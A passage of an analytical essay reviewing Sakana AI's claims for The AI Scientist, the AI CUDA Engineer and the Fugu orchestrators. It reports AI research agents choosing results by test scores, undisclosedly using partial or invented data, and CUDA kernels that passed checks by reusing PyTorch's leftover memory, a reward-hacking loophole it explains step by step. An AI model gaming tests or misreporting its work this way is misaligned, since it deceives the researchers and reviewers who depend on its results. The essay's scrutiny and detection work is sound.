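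This bears on one of the *Nature* paper's main findings, that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. The Automated Reviewer's scores rise clearly with the models' release dates. Uniform leniency would not explain this, since it would raise all the scores equally. But newer models also write more polished prose, and if polish raises the scores, they could rise faster than the quality of the research. Sakana validated the reviewer on papers written by people, which may have different faults from papers by a system that fabricates numbers or tests on its training data. The trend is probably real, given how much language models have improved at coding, but the scores are a poor measure of its size. Even with recent models, the average paper only approached the borderline for a workshop.

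### Faults that reviewers cannot see

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, examined how v2 does its research rather than how its papers read. Their study, *The more you automate, the less you see*, published in the leading scientific journal *PNAS*, tested v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system, on an invented puzzle that neither could have seen before. The systems had to sort rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

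The researchers first asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test a method. Without further information, v2 chose evenly across the levels of difficulty. When they also showed v2 the best existing score on each dataset, it strongly favoured the easy ones, which would make a method look better than it is.

They next tested whether the systems cheated with the test data. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples, which capped honest accuracy at 80% or 70%. They found no clear evidence that either system had looked at the test answers during training. But both systems often used only part of the data, or made up their own, without disclosing this in their papers. Some reported scores beat the cap for that reason. In a separate test of how the systems report results, v2 often replaced the two measures it had been given with others, though not in a way that suggested deliberate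 manipulation.

The clearest fault was in how v2 chooses which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave it five candidate projects, ranked by their training and validation results, which researchers are supposed to use for such choices. They then altered the final test scores so that the worst candidate appeared to have the best score. v2 chose that candidate nearly half the time. The language model that makes the choice sees the test scores, so v2 can run many experiments and report the one that scored best by chance. Developers could remove this fault by hiding the test scores until v2 has chosen.

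The study also tested whether anyone could detect such faults afterwards. A language-model auditor that read only the finished papers was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 81.5% of the time, though that figure may be optimistic because the researchers had planted some of the faults themselves and written detection rules for each type. The poor result from papers alone is a serious problem for Sakana's evidence, since both the workshop reviewers and the Automated Reviewer judged papers without the logs and code. The overlap in the workshop paper is consistent with this result, because Sakana's team found it by reading the code. To its credit, the company had released the code and the data from the workshop experiment, which is close to what Luo and colleagues want journals to require.

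### Was Sakana right about the direction?

Sakana's defenders can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the company saw where research was heading. Lu and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Nature*, writing that once something begins to work in machine learning, better models and more computing power often make it work surprisingly well within a few years. They acknowledge that some weaknesses, such as confident errors, have been hard to fix.

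Luo and colleagues call v1 one of the first attempts to connect all the stages of the research process. By early February 2025, six months after v1's release, the report on it had more than 100 citations and outsiders had copied its code repository over 1,300 times, according to Beel and colleagues. These counts show that v1 drew a lot of attention, but, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, they are weak evidence that the system worked. Beel and colleagues also found that some of v1's most enthusiastic reviewers had never tried it.

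Later systems support the general direction of automating research more than the claim of full automation. Agent Laboratory lets people step in at any stage, and like v2, it chose results by their test scores. Zochi, from the company Intology, got a paper into the main conference of ACL 2025, one of the most prestigious venues in computational linguistics. No paper by The AI Scientist is known to have met so high a standard, but Zochi relied on human experts to check its work at three points. Neither case shows that the developers built on Sakana's code or ideas.

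The strongest evidence that automated research is advancing quickly comes from a much larger company. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The poor quality of v1's papers in 2024 was therefore a bad guide to how automated AI research would progress.

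Completing a whole project is still much harder than completing individual tasks. If a study needed five such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success and no second attempts, it would succeed about 2% of the time. The agents' performance also varied, as they did 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself said people were still central to AI development.

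These gains are better evidence for Sakana's forecast than for its product. The company had said from the start that The AI Scientist would improve as the underlying models did, and the version described in *Nature* ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's figures show that agents can now do much more of a researcher's work, but not that Sakana's pipeline is a good way to organise that work or that its papers can be trusted without someone checking the code.

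## Two performance claims: faster GPU code and the Fugu models

On 20 February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels by evolutionary search. The company claimed that its kernels could run common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build neural networks. Models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so speedups of that size would have made AI much cheaper to train and run. Within a day, outside programmers showed that one of the most dramatic results was false.

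The system first has a language model translate a PyTorch operation into a working kernel. Several models then propose faster versions. A test program compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times the kernels that match. Successful kernels go into an archive, which supplies examples for later tasks.

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested the system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks from Stanford that range from single operations to whole networks. Even before anyone found a fault, their typical results were far more modest than the announcement:

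| | Against ordinary PyTorch | Against PyTorch's own compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the kernel was at least as fast | 186 | 149 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Median speedup on all 250 tasks | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| Median speedup on the 50 whole networks | 1.29 | 0.92 |

The report's abstract gives a speedup of 1.52, which means that a job that took 100 milliseconds now takes 66. This figure leaves out the 64 tasks where the system failed or produced slower code. On whole networks, the typical kernel was slower than the code PyTorch's compiler produces automatically. The speedups of "10 to 100 times" in the announcement were the best cases.

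### How a kernel could pass without doing the work

One kernel that Sakana listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch turned out to be about three times slower when outside users ran it. A flaw in the test program had let bad kernels pass:

1. PyTorch ran first and computed the correct answer, which stayed in the graphics processor's memory.
2. The kernel then asked for memory to hold its own output and received the block that still contained PyTorch's answer.
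3. The kernel left some or all of that block unfilled.
4. The test program read the block, found the correct numbers and passed the kernel.

Suppose the task is to double the numbers 1, 2 and 3. PyTorch runs first and leaves 2, 4 and 6 in memory. A kernel that does nothing then returns the same block of memory, so it appears to have produced the right answer in almost no time. If the kernel runs before PyTorch, the block holds only whatever was there earlier, and the kernel fails. A kernel that does the calculation passes in either order, so running the kernel first identifies the ones that don't.

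*Sakana walks back claims*, a news report from that week, quotes Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, who said the code was wrong in a subtle way. He added that Sakana had run the benchmark twice "with wildly different results", and that this should have made the team stop and think.

The hardware also sets a calculable limit on a kernel's speed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later update to the benchmark, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion of these a second, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping work.

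Sakana may have had an even more direct warning. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. It is unclear whether Sakana found this before the launch, but if it did, it already knew about this kind of cheating and failed to look for more.

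### The apology and the correction

Sakana admitted the problem that week. It said the system had exploited the memory flaw "in a number of cases" and could find other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised to readers, said it had made the tests more robust, and promised to revise the paper and the results. Ha gave a much lower estimate of the gains soon afterwards. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which relays a story in Nikkei Asia, he said preliminary results were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would be a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

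The company only partly corrected the February claims, though people sometimes call this a retraction. It added a note to the February report that describes the flaw and credits an outside user, @main_horse, with helping to find it, but the abstract of that version still gives the 1.52 median. In the note, the company also puts the exploit at "a small percentage of cases", which sounds milder than its public apology. The web address of the original announcement now shows the abstract of a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with no mention of the February claims or the mistake.

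In a later paper, from September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a serious attempt to fix the underlying problem. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they removed the tasks they considered compromised. The drop shows that flawed tasks can account for most of an apparent gain, but not how much of the February result was false, because these were new kernels made with newer models.

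### How much of the fault was KernelBench's?

Sakana's defenders can say that the company used a public benchmark that other groups also trusted. The September paper gives good evidence that many of the tasks were unsuitable. One task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by another matrix. This only requires scaling each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry, but KernelBench's PyTorch code wrote out the whole diagonal matrix and multiplied everything, including the zeros. With 4,096 rows and columns, that takes about 69 billion multiplications instead of 17 million.

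A kernel that took the obvious shortcut ran 51 times faster. It gave the right answer, but a programmer could have removed most of the waste in the PyTorch code by rewriting it. In February, Sakana had presented a speedup of about 57 times on the same operation as one of its largest gains.

Another task used softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The task applied it to one number at a time, so the result was always 1. One kernel filled in 1 without doing the calculation and scored a 124x speedup.

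Lange and colleagues excluded close to 90 of the 200 tasks. Some had outputs that barely varied or were so near zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. Most were excluded because a language model judged their PyTorch code inefficient, and other researchers might reasonably keep some of these.

The benchmark is only a partial excuse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had published its own filtered version of KernelBench six days before Sakana's launch, after finding problems with about 40 tasks. In its February report, Sakana cited METR's work and said it had kept the original tasks to make comparison simple. Lange and colleagues also wrote that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy and for trivial code. Those checks did not catch a kernel listed as 150 times faster, a result that needed a closer look.

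Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting states and input sizes. It covers both the forward pass, which produces a network's answer, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's weights during training. The new system reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on the forward pass and less on the backward pass. Lange and colleagues themselves reported that some kernels were fast only for the input size they had evolved on, although those for a block of an image-recognition network kept their advantage at other sizes. Gains of this size are useful and much more believable than the February headline.

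Researchers at Nvidia, one of Sakana's investors, later examined the kernels Sakana had released. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) chose 59 KernelBench problems that matter for modern language models. For each problem, they took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and had a language model check whether it did the intended work. If it didn't, they moved on to the next fastest.

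They found an acceptable kernel for 52 problems and no correct kernel for two. For the other five, the review rejected every candidate, in three cases because the code only called PyTorch's existing functions and in two because it gamed the test. The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13, calculated as a geometric mean so that a few huge values count for less.

Hari and colleagues calculated the 1.13 figure from a filtered set of the speeds Sakana had reported, and didn't rerun the kernels. The figure covers a different set of problems from the 1.52 median and includes kernels that were slower than PyTorch. Still, it suggests that the typical benefit for language models was small.

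The same study supports the defence that cheating is a general problem. One of Nvidia's own systems averaged a speedup of 2.85 with the filter and would have averaged 5.34 without it. Telling the agents not to cheat did not reliably help, and in one setup cheating attempts rose from 50 to 95.

The correction also helped others. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab thanked Sakana, along with METR, Nvidia and others, for helping to reveal the benchmark's strengths and limits. The lab repaired or replaced faulty tasks and made many of them larger, because some had finished so quickly that the time needed to start a kernel dominated the measurement. In the newsletter *Import AI 401*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) called some of Sakana's results impressive despite the "bogus" kernels. Sakana also deserves credit for releasing the code, which let outsiders find the error quickly. But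 the lapse is harder to excuse because Sakana could have run the same checks before the announcement.

### How Fugu works

In June 2026 Sakana launched two orchestrators, Fugu and Fugu Ultra, which answer questions by calling other companies' models. Sakana wrote in its launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, that Fugu Ultra "stands shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. The dispute over Fugu is more about what the scores show than whether they are correct.

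According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the models that Fugu can call include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The basic Fugu is a small decision-maker built on a language model. It reads a request, scores each available model and sends the request to one of them. It doesn't write any text at this stage, so the choice adds little delay.

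Sakana trained it by running every model several times on problems with known answers. If r_j is model j's average success on a problem, the share of preference that Fugu should learn to give it is

p_j = exp(r_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(r_k/τ)

where τ controls how strongly Fugu favours the best model. Suppose three models succeed 100%, 50% and 0% of the time, and τ is 0.5. Their shares come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. This teaches Fugu more than a simple label for the winner would, because it also learns which model is the second-best choice. Sakana then refined the decision-maker with a variant of CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm it had used for model merging. This time it scored candidates by whether they completed whole tasks, such as long coding sessions.

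Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies the instructions, the model that should carry them out, and which earlier answers that model receives. The plan might assign one model to design a program, a second to write it, and a third to look for faults without access to the design. Limiting what each model receives keeps the first attempt from influencing all the others. In training, a plan earned 0 if the system could not read it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right one.

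### What the scores show

Sakana AI compared both orchestrators with the three models named above. The last column shows the best of those three on each test.

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Claude) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
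| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder problems) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Claude) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Claude) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
| τ³ Banking (dialogue) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Claude and GPT) |
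| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |

Fugu Ultra beat all three models on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and trailed on three. Some of the leads are tiny. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the gap is two or three answers. The gains in software repair and command-line work are larger. On the command-line tasks, even the basic Fugu beat GPT-5.5, although it mostly used GPT-5.5 itself and switched to Claude at difficult points in debugging. This is good evidence that choosing between models can improve results.

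On the software repair test, however, the basic version of Fugu scored 59.0, about ten points below Claude's 69.2, so on these figures a user would have done better to call Claude every time. The comparison isn't exact, because Sakana ran Fugu with simple tools of its own choosing but took most of the rivals' scores from their makers. Differences in tools could have helped or hurt either side.

The comparison with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview has the same weakness. Neither model was publicly accessible at the time, so Sakana relied on Anthropic's figures. When both models had a score, Sakana used the higher one, which was fair to Anthropic. But "shoulder-to-shoulder" is vague about how close two scores must be, and on how many tests.

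Sakana AI also claimed that its models "consistently outperform" the three rivals in practical applications. One of its examples was AutoResearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to reduce its prediction error. Fugu Ultra's average final error over three runs was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best rival. The 0.0007 difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which was 0.0019 for Fugu Ultra and 0.0011 for the rival. Fugu Ultra may be slightly better at this task, but three runs are too few to show it.

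The table of scores also omits what each answer cost, and Fugu Ultra can call a top model at each of five steps. A fairer test would give a single model the same budget, for instance by letting it try several times and check its own work. This objection applies much less to the basic Fugu, which calls only one model at a time.

The launch post offers little evidence from users. About 500 people had tried Fugu before its release, and Sakana quoted three of them. A software engineer said Fugu found more than 20 issues in a code review where other tools found about three, but did not say how many of those issues were real. An executive liked how well it kept a consistent persona, but rated its raw output "on par with" top models. Sakana chose which testimonials to publish, so they are weak evidence of typical results.

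### Dependence on rivals and export controls

Critics can fairly object that Fugu's strength comes largely from models that Sakana doesn't own. Sakana doesn't hide this, and argues that coordinating models is a separate way to improve AI and that Fugu will get better whenever the models it uses do. Two papers at ICLR 2026 presented the research behind Fugu. Sakana's argument is reasonable, but coordinating existing models is a different achievement from training one as strong as Fable 5, and the launch headline blurred the distinction.

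The weakest claim is that Fugu offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Sakana AI pointed to export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a reason not to depend on one supplier. If one company cuts off access, Fugu can send requests elsewhere. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, so a broad US restriction could remove all three at once and leave Fugu only as good as the remaining models.

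Sakana responds that customers can exclude models without retraining Fugu, and that it plans to add open models and its own. Removing a model should be easy, since Fugu can ignore that model's score. Adding one probably takes some training, because Fugu has to learn what the new model is good at. The launch post gives no benchmark scores for Fugu with every American model removed. Fugu therefore offers some protection against losing one supplier, but the post doesn't show that it protects against export controls in general.

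Outsiders could settle the kernel dispute in a day by downloading and running the code. Paying users can test Fugu too, but the June results are harder to reproduce because the models behind the service change.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* product page now lists four versions of the service, including Fugu Max, which aims for lower cost, and Fugu Cyber, for security work. Sakana reports that version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra was best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks. One of those five is the company's own internal test, and none of the five appeared in the June table, so the results don't show how much the system has improved. Fugu is not yet available in the European Union, where the company says it is still working to meet data protection and other rules.
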